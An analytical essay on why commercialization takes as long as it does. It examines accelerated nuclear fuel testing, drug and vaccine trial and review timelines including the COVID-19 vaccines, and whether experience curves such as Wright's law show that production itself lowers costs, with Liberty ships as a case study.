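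When irradiation gets faster, a later step can become the one that limits the schedule. Idaho National Laboratory started the FAST project in 2018 and put the first pins into its Advanced Test Reactor in 2020. The laboratory's *Fission Accelerated Steady-state Testing (FAST)* reports that 50 specimens were irradiated to as much as 5 percent burnup in one operating cycle. The first pins came out after that cycle, then waited several years while staff modified equipment in the hot cell, a shielded room where operators handle radioactive objects by remote control. The laboratory's *Examination of FAST-1 Accelerated Fission Rate Metallic Fuel Test* describes the first destructive examinations, in 2023. The experiment took about five years, and the pins spent more of that time waiting for the hot cell than in the reactor.

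The examination also showed that the fuel's behavior contradicted many expectations about metallic fuels. The cause might be the fuel designs or the faster irradiation. To separate the two, Idaho included control pins that copy older designs from two sodium-cooled test reactors, EBR-II and FFTF. *Comparison of FAST and Historical Irradiation Testing of U-Zr Fuels* (Beausoleil, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new results. According to its summary, it presents both evidence that the scaled-down test works and "potential limitations for certain performance behaviors".

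No developer appears to have taken a new fuel all the way to a licence by this route in the five years since the white paper, but the NRC has approved some of the steps. Nuclear News' *UIUC microreactor fuel qualification methodology gets safety approval* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the NRC accepted a qualification methodology for the fuel of a small reactor that the University of Illinois plans to build, about 13 months after the university submitted it. The approval covers a description of the fuel and a plan for testing it. World Nuclear News' *First Lightbridge fuel samples removed from INL's Advanced Test Reactor* (2026) reports that another new fuel, from the company Lightbridge, completed an early step in June 2026, when its first samples left the test reactor.

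Work to extend the limits of familiar fuel is further along. The NRC approved higher burnup for two existing designs from the French company Framatome after nearly six years of supporting work, according to NEI Magazine. That is longer than the five years the Working Group hopes to need for a completely new fuel. GE Vernova is gathering similar evidence at the pace of reactor operation. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Energy Security Monitor Vol. 1 No. 3* reports that operators removed some GE Vernova fuel assemblies from a power reactor in 2023 and later reloaded them for another cycle, to take them past the current licensing limit before laboratory staff examine them.

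### Ion beams in place of a reactor

Particle accelerators can damage a material much faster than a reactor does. Researchers fire heavy ions at a sample, and the ions knock atoms out of place as neutrons would. Neutrons also set off nuclear reactions that leave helium in the metal, so a second beam implants helium. To imitate a fusion reactor, researchers add a third beam, which implants hydrogen. Gary Was of the University of Michigan, who has worked on the method for more than three decades, says it can predict how a material will behave in a reactor 1,000 times faster than a test reactor can, at a thousandth of the cost. At that rate, ten years of exposure would take less than four days.

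The main uncertainty is whether ions cause the same damage as neutrons. Neutrons pass through an entire component, but heavy ions at the usual energies penetrate only a few micrometres, and the layer they alter is too thin for standard strength tests. Ions also do their damage so quickly that atoms have little time to move back or gather into clusters. Researchers usually compensate by heating the sample above the reactor's temperature. This is another Arrhenius-style correction, so it depends on knowing the right activation energy.

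Because the method therefore needs checking against reactor data, Was's group compares the method's predictions with samples from test reactors, then extends the relationship to higher doses. Some advanced designs call for doses that no reactor has yet delivered, so predictions for them are extrapolations. The standards body ASTM was considering the procedure in early 2026, and a standard would give regulators something definite to judge. The claims of speed come from an announcement by a university that is arranging to license the method. The fuel Working Group sees a more modest role for ion beams in screening candidate materials and checking models.

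### Whether better models save time or only satisfy regulators

Arguably, better models mostly persuade regulators to ask for less evidence. Matthews, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Multiscale Uncertainty Propagation in Support of Accelerated Fuel Qualification* that the goal is to reduce the number of experiments needed for approval, not to replace the traditional approach. Each remaining test takes as long as before, because simulation does not speed up fission. In *Bayesian Calibration of UO2 Creep Rates*, Galvin, Schneider and colleagues (2026) narrowed the uncertainty in a model of fuel pellet creep without any new irradiation. They applied statistics to published measurements and used a neural network in place of the slow full calculation. This does not change how the fuel creeps, but it gives a regulator less reason to demand a wide safety margin. If models saved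 time only in this way, the NRC could save the same years by asking for less evidence, and part of the 20 years would reflect a standard of proof rather than a physical limit.

Even without a regulator, a developer would need to know whether a fuel works, because it would lose its reactor if it loaded fuel that swelled and jammed. Models save sequence time under any regulator by preventing failed rounds of testing. In one example from the white paper, researchers modelled how gas escapes from uranium dioxide with added chromium oxide. Because the model includes the fuel's chemistry, they could estimate the effect of changing the recipe without a new irradiation campaign. Models also make fast tests usable, because the steeper temperature gradient and undamaged cladding in those tests must be corrected for before the results apply to a real rod.

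Suppose, as an invented example, that qualification takes three consecutive rounds, each with four years in the reactor and two years to make and examine the samples, for a total of 18 years. A model good enough to make one round unnecessary saves six years. Thin rods that cut each irradiation to one year save nine. With both changes, the programme takes two rounds of three years, or six years in total, if the regulator accepts a fast test as the final one. If the last round must run at normal speed, the programme takes nine years, so the regulator's acceptance accounts for three of the 12 years saved.

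The real proportions are unknown, partly because sources disagree about what the target includes. The white paper's five years cover the whole qualification, whereas *Integrating Advanced Modeling and Accelerated Testing for a Modernized Fuel Qualification Paradigm*, from the same year, estimates five to seven years for the first stages alone. The white paper also says that full qualification will eventually require tests to full burnup in realistic conditions. A fuel meant to spend 12 years in a reactor cannot complete such a test in five. The group proposes collecting the later data from a demonstration reactor that is already running, which means operating on partial evidence and extending the limits as the fuel ages.

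Regulators have begun to accommodate this. NRC guidance discusses accelerated techniques and programmes in which a few test specimens run ahead of the rest of the fuel. *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the NRC also decided that commercial applicants may use test data from government demonstration reactors. The agency will still judge the safety of each commercial project itself, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026). The rule saves testing time where a company would otherwise have repeated an exposure that the government had already paid for.

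Relying on models also involves waiting, because they are only as trustworthy as the slow experiments behind them. According to the white paper, data are even scarcer for nuclear materials than for materials science in general. Its strongest example of prediction from basic physics is uranium dioxide, which power reactors have used as fuel for more than half a century. A good model would help most with an unfamiliar fuel, but that is where developers have the fewest long tests to check it against.

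## Drugs and vaccines: trial time, waiting time and review time

A new drug usually spends about a decade in human trials and regulatory review. Companies spend part of that time waiting for patients' bodies to respond, and the rest recruiting patients, planning the next trial and waiting for decisions. Researchers can't speed up a patient's disease the way nuclear engineers can age fuel faster by using a thin rod, so most attempts to save time focus on recruitment, planning and review.

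### The stages and their lengths

A company tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals, then asks a regulator for permission to test it in people. Phase I trials test safety and dose. Phase II trials check for side effects and signs that the drug works. Phase III trials compare it with a standard treatment or a placebo in larger groups. The regulator then reviews the results. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a report for the US health department, estimates the average length of each stage.

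| Stage | Average length (months) | Time until the next stage starts (months) | Average patients per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-clinical work | 31.2 | 31.2 | none |
| Phase I | 27.8 | 16.6 | 51 |
| Phase II | 34.0 | about 27 | 235 |
| Phase III | 38.0 | about 26 | 630 |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 16.2 | none |
| Total | 147 (12.3 years) | 117 (9.8 years) | |

The totals differ because companies often start a phase before the previous one has finished. Sertkaya and Berger took the amount of overlap from a 2016 study and scaled it to their own phase lengths. The review figure includes the time companies take to answer the FDA's questions and ranges from 9.6 months for cancer drugs to 31.7 months for pain and anaesthesia drugs.

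The overlapping stages add up to a little over seven years from the start of Phase I. Studies that use actual dates give longer times. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, found a median of 8.3 years from the first human trial to approval for 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells data about them, puts the figure for 2025 at ten years. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an IQVIA executive, this was up from 8.9 years in 2024 and matched the 2022 peak.

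These figures describe the drugs that succeed. Sertkaya and Berger estimate that only 8.5 percent of candidates in non-clinical work reach the market, and that 36 percent of those in Phase II go on to Phase III. Roland (2026), however, in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports an early sign of better results in programmes that use AI. The low odds make companies reluctant, between phases, to pay for a trial that will probably never happen.

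### What sets the length of a trial

Some trials measure every patient after a fixed time. A diabetes trial might measure blood sugar after six months, so it ends six months after the last patient joins, however many patients there are. Other trials count events such as heart attacks, deaths or infections, and these have to continue until enough events have happened to tell the drug's effect from chance. For two groups of equal size, statisticians commonly estimate the number with

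events needed ≈ 42 / (ln *r*)²

where *r* is the risk on the drug divided by the risk in the comparison group. The constant 42 gives the trial a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. The waiting time then depends on how many patients are at risk and how often events occur.

| Drug cuts the yearly risk | Events needed | Follow-up with 5,000 patients | Follow-up with 10,000 patients |
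|---|---|---|---|
| From 4% to 3% | about 510 | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |
| From 4% to 2% | about 90 | 7 months | 3.5 months |

A drug with a large effect therefore finishes its trial much sooner. Enrolling more patients also shortens a trial, but recruiting them takes time. Suppose clinics can recruit 300 patients a month for the drug with the smaller effect. A trial of 5,000 people would reach its 510 events about 43 months after opening. Doubling the trial to 10,000 people would shorten this only to about 34 months, because recruitment alone would take 33. Doubling the recruitment rate as well would shorten it to about 26 months.

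The median time to enrol a trial's patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025. The IQVIA executive blames overloaded clinics and complicated trial rules, but part of the increase came from a change in the mix of trials. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that cancer trials, which are slow to fill, enrolled faster than before but made up more of the total.

### The gaps between phases

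White space is time in a drug's development when no trial is running. Ken Getz's group at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development measured it for drugs and biological medicines approved between 2008 and 2018 (*Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2021). Of the 377 products approved, the group analysed only those that had not gone through an expedited review, and Getz did not say how many that left. In 82 percent of these programmes, an average of 17 months passed between the end of Phase II and the start of the main Phase III trials. The other 18 percent had no gap because the two phases overlapped. Counting those as zero gives an average of about 14 months for the whole group.

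The average gap grew from 12 months for drugs approved in 2008–2013 to 21.6 months for those approved in 2014–2018. Expedited programmes probably have shorter gaps, so 17 months is likely too high for a typical new drug today. IQVIA (2025) uses a broader measure, the total of all the gaps between trials in a programme, which fell from 32 months in 2022 to 17 months in 2024. The match with the Tufts figure is a coincidence. The IQVIA Institute reports that the gaps lengthened again by three months in 2025.

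Some of the time between Phase II and Phase III goes to necessary work. Staff must clean the Phase II data, choose a dose, write the Phase III plan and agree it with regulators. One company told the Tufts group that negotiating with regulators and finalising the plan took four to five months, about a quarter of the average gap. Manufacturing can take longer still, because companies want to run Phase III with the version of the drug they will sell, and scaling up a complex formulation can take months or years.

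Much of the rest comes from doing tasks in sequence. Clinical Trials Arena, in an article promoting a contract research firm's white paper, describes statisticians who wait for the final data before they start programming, and departments that review a trial plan one after another. Planning for the next phase often stops until managers decide whether to continue. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 17 months into work and idle time. The programmes with no gap show that companies can sometimes avoid waiting, although they probably overlap phases mostly when early results look unusually good.

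Companies also delay preparing for Phase III to avoid wasting money, since about 64 percent of drugs in Phase II never reach it. Whether the savings justify the delay depends on how much a day is worth. Brown and colleagues note that companies have paid $100 million or more for a voucher that shortens the FDA's review target by 120 days, or more than $800,000 a day. If preparing Phase III early costs $10 million and saves six months, the expected waste is $6.4 million. About one drug in five that enters Phase II reaches the market, so early preparation pays off if a day is worth more than about $170,000, before allowing for the years until sales begin. Voucher buyers usually expect large sales, so a day is worth less for a typical drug. Even so, the comparison suggests that some of the idle time costs companies more than it saves them. A small company may have to wait anyway, because it needs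 good Phase II results to raise money for Phase III.

### COVID-19 vaccines as a natural experiment

The Covid-19 pandemic showed how quickly vaccines can be developed and authorized when nearly everyone involved wants to hurry. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and eleven months later the FDA authorized two vaccines for emergency use. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s.

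| Step | Moderna | Pfizer and BioNTech |
|---|---|---|
| First volunteer vaccinated | 16 March | 23 April |
| Large final-stage trial starts | 27 July | 27 July |
| First efficacy result | 16 November | 9 November |
| Request for US authorization | 30 November | 20 November |
| US authorization | 18 December | 11 December |

Britain had already authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December.

The developers overlapped steps that companies usually take one after another. Moderna vaccinated its first volunteers while animal studies were still under way, and started its final trial while still following its Phase II volunteers. Pfizer ran Phases II and III as a single trial. Regulators read the data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

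Governments and companies also spent money before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government gave Moderna about $955 million for development and agreed in August to pay about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer paid for its own development, but in July the government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine won authorization. Both companies made doses while their trials ran, which did not shorten the trials but let vaccination begin within days of authorization.

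Several steps were much shorter for the Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna enrolled 30,000 people in about three months, and the wait between trial phases almost disappeared. The FDA reviewed Pfizer's request in three weeks and Moderna's in less. Both requests were for emergency authorization, which requires less evidence than full approval. Pfizer's vaccine did not receive full approval until August 2021.

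The biological waits did not get shorter. Pfizer's doses were still three weeks apart and Moderna's four. In October 2020 the FDA asked for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose, because side effects of vaccines usually appear within six weeks. For a typical Pfizer volunteer, the dose interval and follow-up took about 82 days, or 70 percent of the 116 days between the start of the final trial and the request for authorization. Developers did not save time by running small trials either. Pfizer enrolled more than 43,000 people, about 70 times the average Phase III trial in Sertkaya and Berger's estimates. The developers did postpone the longest observations. Nobody knew in December 2020 how long protection would last, and doctors linked the vaccines to rare cases of heart inflammation only in 2021, after millions of people had been vaccinated.

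Research on the platform and antigen used in Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine had begun long before the pandemic. The antigen is the part of the virus that the vaccine shows to the immune system. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way to stop the body from overreacting to injected messenger RNA. In 2018 regulators approved the first RNA drug carried in tiny fat particles. Researchers working on the related MERS virus had already found how to hold the spike protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies, so Moderna and its government partners could settle on a design within days. The delay would be more than a decade if it were counted from this earlier work. Money could not have replaced this knowledge. By 2020 there was still no approved HIV vaccine after more than 30 years of research.

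High infection rates shortened the wait for cases in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. People who received the placebo caught symptomatic COVID-19 at a rate of about 7 percent a year. At that rate, the placebo group of some 18,000 people would take about six and a half weeks to reach the 164 cases the company had planned for. At a tenth of that rate, it would have taken more than a year.

The purchase guarantees removed the usual doubt about demand, and governments backed several candidates at once, which made it more likely that at least one would finish quickly. The fastest vaccines are therefore a selected sample. Merck abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021, and the German company CureVac reported a vaccine efficacy of less than 50 percent that June. The dates alone are not enough to separate the effects of these changes, but they show that a vaccine of this kind does not biologically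 require most of the usual decade. The same changes would save much less time for a drug for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's, because its trials would still have to wait for patients to decline.

### Deliberate infection and surrogate endpoints

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then expose them to the disease. They don't have to wait for people to catch it by chance, and they need dozens of volunteers instead of thousands. The FDA approved the cholera vaccine Vaxchora in 2016 largely on such evidence. The vaccine was 90 percent effective in volunteers who drank cholera bacteria ten days after vaccination and 80 percent effective after three months.

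In the spring of 2020, some scientists and ethicists proposed challenge trials for COVID-19, arguing that young, healthy adults could reasonably accept a small risk to save many lives, as living kidney donors do. Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment for volunteers who became seriously ill, and that nobody knew the long-term effects of infection. Results from people in their twenties might also not apply to the elderly, who were most at risk. And a small trial cannot detect rare side effects, so thousands of people would have had to receive the vaccine anyway.

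The first COVID-19 challenge trial began in Britain in March 2021, when vaccines were already in use. Researchers exposed 36 unvaccinated volunteers aged 18 to 29 to the virus to find a suitable dose. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill. Preparing a safe stock of virus and getting ethical approval had taken most of a year.

Starting challenge trials earlier would probably have saved little time for the Pfizer vaccine. The company had its efficacy result on 9 November and the required safety follow-up about ten days later. Because the two waits ran in parallel, removing the wait for infections would still have left the wait for safety data. Supporters of challenge trials could reply that a regulator with proof of efficacy in September might have allowed the most vulnerable people to have the vaccine earlier, with less follow-up, though that would have changed the standard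 of proof. Challenge trials save more time when infections are rare. When cases fell in Britain in the summer of 2020, Oxford University's vaccine team relied on extra trial sites in Brazil and South Africa, where more people were catching the virus.

Surrogate endpoints, such as bone density in osteoporosis, also cut the waiting time. The FDA's accelerated approval programme lets companies sell a drug for a serious disease on this kind of evidence and confirm the benefit later. Brown and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval reached the market 3.0 years sooner than others (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5 years). Priority review, which speeds up the FDA's reading of an application, cut review time by 103 days but had no detectable effect on total time to market. The three-year difference is not purely an effect of the accelerated approval programme, because drugs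 that qualify for it often treat deadly diseases and may show their effects sooner.

The lung cancer drug osimertinib went from its first human trial to accelerated approval in 984 days, the shortest time in the sample. Full approval followed 16 months later. Surrogate measures can also speed up later versions of a product. Once researchers had linked antibody levels to protection against COVID-19, the FDA could authorize boosters for new variants without waiting for infection data. In June 2022 it asked manufacturers to target two new variants, and it authorized the boosters two months later.

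The main objection to shortening trials by measuring a marker is that a drug can improve the marker and still harm the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebos. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. A trial that measured only heartbeats would have finished sooner but made the drugs look beneficial.

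### Review times and trial approval since 2025

Review accounts for a small part of the total, and it was already fairly quick before the recent reforms. The FDA's median review time for the novel drugs it approved in 2024 was 11.7 months, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. In *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs*, Al-Faruque (2025) gives Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) figures for six regulators. The submission gap in the table is how long a company waits to apply to a regulator after first applying elsewhere.

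| Regulator, 2024 | Median approval time (days) | Median submission gap (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 290 | 727 |
| United States | 356 | 0 |
| Canada | 363 | 262 |
| Australia | 369 | 219 |
| European Union | 430 | 49 |
| Switzerland | 444 | 417 |

Japan approved drugs fastest but received them last, mainly because companies chose to apply in other countries first. A faster Japanese review could have removed only a small part of the wait. The gap for Japan had grown to 807 days by 2025, according to Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026).

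In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot programme that aimed to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two for drugs that served national priorities. The target excludes the roughly 60 days that companies spend settling problems with reviewers before they submit. Of the 22 drugs with vouchers, 12 had won approval by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. Eight months is about 7 percent of a ten-year path to market. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Critics also suspected that the agency favoured companies that had agreed to President Trump's demands on drug prices.

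Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the voucher programme, which the health department denies. Fast reviews don't necessarily depend on it. The FDA approved the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib in August, a month after the company completed its application (Wu, 2026, *Revolution drug heralded as a pancreatic cancer breakthrough cleared by FDA*). The drug had a voucher, but McGovern reports that it skipped the programme's special council and moved at a pace typical of breakthrough cancer drugs under older rules. Pink Sheet found that review times for new drugs as a whole barely changed in 2025.

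American officials are now more concerned about early trials. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) contrasts Phase I trials that take up to two years in the United States with similar trials that take nine months in China, but it cites no data and compares a maximum with what may be a typical figure. In September 2026 the FDA opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and reviewers read parts of them early, to avoid trials being put on hold during the 30 days the agency has to object (FDA 2026). Those 30 days are only about 4 percent of a two-year trial, and the FDA itself blames much of the delay on steps after it gives permission, including ethics reviews, contracts with hospitals and recruitment.

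China has shortened its review of trial applications. Since 2019, companies have been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, and the average review takes about 50. In 2025 the regulator added a 30-working-day route for priority drugs, on condition that the first Chinese patient joins the trial within 12 weeks, according to *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025) from CCFDIE, an exchange body linked to the regulator. Thirty working days is about six weeks, so even this route allows more time than the FDA's 30 calendar days. If China completes Phase I trials much faster, the advantage must come mostly from other steps, such as preparing applications, setting up hospital trial sites and recruiting patients.

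China's output has also grown. *China plans more support for pharma innovation* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the country approved a record 76 innovative drugs in 2025 and 59 more by September 2026. Companies registered more than 2,900 trials of new drugs there in 2025, up 18 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's innovative drugs gain wider global reach, signaling growing recognition* (2026). The IQVIA Institute, by contrast, found that companies based in China started fewer trials that year. The sources may differ because the Chinese register includes trials by foreign companies. None of these figures measures how long each drug takes.

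## Experience curves and whether production itself lowers costs

A product can pass every test and still cost more than most people will pay. Commercialization is then delayed until the cost falls, which usually happens as companies make more of the product. If production itself lowers the cost, a government or company can shorten the delay by making more units sooner, even at a loss. If the cost falls for other reasons, making more units early spends extra money without shortening the delay.

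### How Wright's law turns into a waiting time

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the labour that went into each aeroplane against the number the factory had already built. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost by about the same percentage. Economists now call this pattern Wright's law or the experience curve. If the first unit costs C₁, the cost after *x* units is

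C(*x*) = C₁ · *x*^(−*b*)

and the learning rate, the percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). With *b* = 0.32 the learning rate is 20 percent, so the second unit costs 80 percent as much as the first, the fourth 64 percent and the eighth 51 percent.

Halving the cost takes 1/*b* doublings of cumulative production. The last column of the table assumes that output doubles every two years, so cumulative production soon doubles every two years too.

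| Learning rate | *b* | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Growth in cumulative production | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 13.5 | 11,700-fold | 27 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 6.6 | 96-fold | 13 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 3.1 | 8.6-fold | 6 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.9-fold | 4 |

A small error in the learning rate therefore causes a large error in the predicted delay. If a planner expects a learning rate of 20 percent and the actual rate is 10 percent, the delay is seven years longer than expected.

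According to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, the world had installed 0.3 megawatts (MW) of solar panels by 1976 and 578,553 MW by 2019, which is nearly 21 doublings in 43 years, or about one every two years. The price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt over the same period. The article calculates a learning rate of 19.3 percent from these figures, but they imply about 24 percent. The error comes from using 0.31 as the exponent *b*. The price was on average 31 percent higher at the start of each doubling than at the end, which is a fall of 24 percent. Published studies of solar panels give an average learning rate of about 20 percent.

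Growth in production affects how fast costs fall as much as the learning rate does. If a factory makes the same number of units every year, each doubling of cumulative production takes as long as all the production before it. After ten years of steady output, a product with a 20 percent learning rate would need another 76 years at the same output for its cost to halve.

### Why a good fit does not prove causation

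Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call the result a learning curve and proposed three explanations for it. Many later readers have been less careful, although a straight line on logarithmic paper can appear even when production has no effect on cost.

*How useful are learning curves, really?*, an article in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, describes a hypothetical solar industry in which advances in basic science cut the cost of panels by 20 percent every two years, however many are made, and each 20 percent price cut doubles demand. By 1976 the industry has made 0.4 MW of panels in total, half of it in the last two years. After the next price cut, customers buy 0.4 MW over two years, which brings the total to 0.8 MW. After the following one, they buy 0.8 MW, which brings the total to 1.6 MW. Cost falls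 20 percent with every doubling of total production, so the industry follows a perfect 20 percent experience curve, although it has learned nothing from making panels. Economists call this reverse causality, because lower prices cause more production. If a government bought extra panels in this industry, costs would not fall any sooner.

Cumulative production can also be correlated with other causes of falling costs. Gavin Sinclair, Steven Klepper and Wesley Cohen studied more than a thousand products of one large company's specialty chemicals division. According to the economist Peter Thompson's summary in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997), the differences in learning rates came largely from research on manufacturing processes. Cumulative production predicted cost cuts because products that had sold well were likely to keep selling well, and cutting the cost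 of each unit saves more when a company expects to make more units. If that explanation is right, a firm order for future units could prompt the same research before the company has made many.

For most products, a regression on both cumulative production and calendar time cannot reliably separate the effect of experience from that of other progress, because the two variables are almost identical. The output of most products grows exponentially, so cumulative production does too, and more smoothly, because adding up past output evens out the good and bad years. Its logarithm therefore rises in nearly a straight line, as calendar time does. This problem is known as collinearity, and estimates may change sign when a researcher adds or removes a few observations. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) cites a study of the chemical industry in which all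 the correlations between such variables exceeded 90 percent.

The economist William Nordhaus put these problems into one small model in 2014. Unit cost *c* falls with cumulative production *Z*, and also at a rate *a* per year for all other reasons:

*c* = *c*₀ · *Z*^(−*b*) · e^(−*at*)

Demand grows by itself at a rate *d* per year and also rises by *ε* percent for each 1 percent cut in price. When production grows steadily, an analyst who fits a simple experience curve finds the exponent

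*β* = (*a* + *bd*) / (*d* + *aε*)

instead of the true *b*. The two are equal when *a* is zero, and otherwise *β* is too high. Suppose the true learning rate is 10 percent (*b* = 0.15), other progress cuts costs by 5 percent a year, demand grows by 10 percent a year, and a 1 percent price cut raises sales by 1 percent. Then *β* = 0.065 / 0.15 = 0.43, which looks like a learning rate of 26 percent. The line fits the data perfectly, and the analyst expects production to lower costs more than twice as fast as it really does.

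Thompson's 2012 article reached a similar result by simulation. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, costs in the simulation depended only on time and on random shocks that faded gradually, and lower prices raised demand. Regressions still showed an effect of experience, although Thompson had not included one.

Experience curves can still forecast well even if production does not itself lower costs. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected between 10 and 39 years of cost and production data on each of 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors. For each past year, they fitted several formulas to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, but a rule that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year did nearly as well, because cumulative production had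 grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. If costs fall at a rate *m* per year and cumulative production grows at a rate *g*, the data will follow Wright's law with *b* = *m*/*g*, whatever caused the fall. A formula based only on annual output gave worse short-term forecasts, which suggests that past production does carry some information of its own. Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's formula, which includes both time and experience, because its forecasting errors were large and erratic even though it fitted past data well.

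Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out when forecasts from Wright's law should differ from those of the rule based on time. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the two rules have identical expected errors. Wright's law has an advantage only when production growth fluctuates a great deal, and for most of the 51 products they tested, growth did not fluctuate that much. Either rule can therefore be used to forecast the price of solar panels under current trends, but the choice matters when deciding whether to subsidise more panels, because the rule based on time predicts that a subsidy would not lower costs.

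The sample of technologies is also biased. A new product that never gets cheaper usually disappears, so the products with long records are mostly those whose costs fell.

A study of a car assembly plant gives more direct evidence that factories improve with experience. The economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson followed the plant for a year after a major redesign, and it received no important new technology in that time. Defects per car fell quickly at first and then more slowly, in line with Wright's law. For example, workers noticed that two neighbouring parts sometimes fitted badly, traced the fault to a moulded component and changed the chemical mix of the plastic. But these results are for defects, and a plant's costs may not fall at the same rate.

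A theoretical model from 2000 by Philip Auerswald and three co-authors suggests why improvement might slow down in this way. In the model, a factory with a 100-step process makes the same amount every period, which rules out reverse causality. It tries random changes to individual steps and keeps those that raise overall productivity. About half of all changes help early on, but improvements later become rare because most steps already work well and changing one also disturbs four others. Over much of the product's life, the simulated costs look like an experience curve. In such a model, cost depends on how many changes the factory has tried, so a company that could test changes without making more units, for instance in an accurate simulation, would reach a low cost with less production.

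### Liberty ships

The best-known evidence for learning by doing comes from Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that the United States built during the Second World War. Sixteen shipyards delivered 2,580 of them in four years. Workers welded large sections in prefabrication areas, and cranes lifted the sections onto the ways, where the hull was assembled. Labour productivity rose by an average of 40 percent a year for three years. In 1945 Allen Searle calculated that each doubling of a yard's cumulative output cut the labour hours per ship by 12 to 24 percent.

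In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping tried to separate the effect of experience from the effects of a shipyard's other inputs. Rapping's equation related the monthly deliveries of 15 yards to their labour hours, number of slipways, cumulative output and the date. With labour and slipways held constant, a doubling of cumulative output was associated with 11 to 34 percent more deliveries, depending on the version of the equation. The date made no significant difference. Rapping urged "extreme caution" in interpreting the results, but in 1993 the economist Robert Lucas called the shipbuilding data "the best evidence I know of" on how productivity improves on the job.

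In a 1997 draft, Thompson challenged this reading with records from the National Archives, mostly from the California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship), one of the largest yards.

| Liberty ship built at Calship | Labour hours | Days to build |
|---|---|---|
| First, delivered in February 1942 | 1,735,000 | 273 |
| Fastest, delivered in June 1943 | 406,000 | 31 |
| Last, delivered in May 1944 | 475,000 | 48 |

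Calship built 336 Liberty ships, which is 8.4 doublings from the first. The average learning rate between the first ship and the last was about 14 percent, within Searle's range. Thompson argued that the hours fell for other reasons.

Rapping had measured capital by the number of ways, which barely changed within a yard even as its equipment changed a great deal. The US Maritime Commission, which ran the programme, first approved $9.1 million for Calship's 14 ways and the facilities around them, and later approved nearly twice that amount for other improvements. On 16 January 1942 it ordered 109 more ships from Calship and approved $2.8 million for prefabrication buildings and automatic welding. On 16 June 1942 it ordered 60 more and approved $1.9 million for larger cranes and more welding equipment. The logarithms of cumulative investment and cumulative output had a correlation of 0.91.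 When Thompson replaced cumulative output with cumulative investment in Rapping's equation, the estimated exponent was 0.34, compared with 0.30 before. The apparent effect of experience could therefore have been the effect of better equipment.

One possible reply is that experience taught the managers which equipment to buy. Vice Admiral Howard Vickery, the Commission's vice-chairman, told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". Thompson answered that the large investments came immediately after unexpected orders, such as those that followed the attack on Pearl Harbor. This explains why the Commission spent the money when it did, but does not show how much Calship had learned from its first dozen ships about whether to buy cranes or welding machines.

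Part of the gain came from lower quality. In January 1943 the day-old tanker Schenectady split in two while moored in calm water in Oregon. By the end of the war, more than 15 percent of the Liberty fleet had been lost or had needed extensive repairs because of fractures. Some welders who earned bonuses for speed had filled joints with loose metal and welded over the top. Thompson estimated that at Calship the fall in direct labour from 1.25 million to 350,000 hours per ship raised the probability of a fracture from about zero to almost one third. Design changes in the spring of 1943 lowered it to about one tenth. Even so, adjusting for fractures reduced the measured productivity gain only slightly, by no more than 3 percent of the hours the first ship had required.

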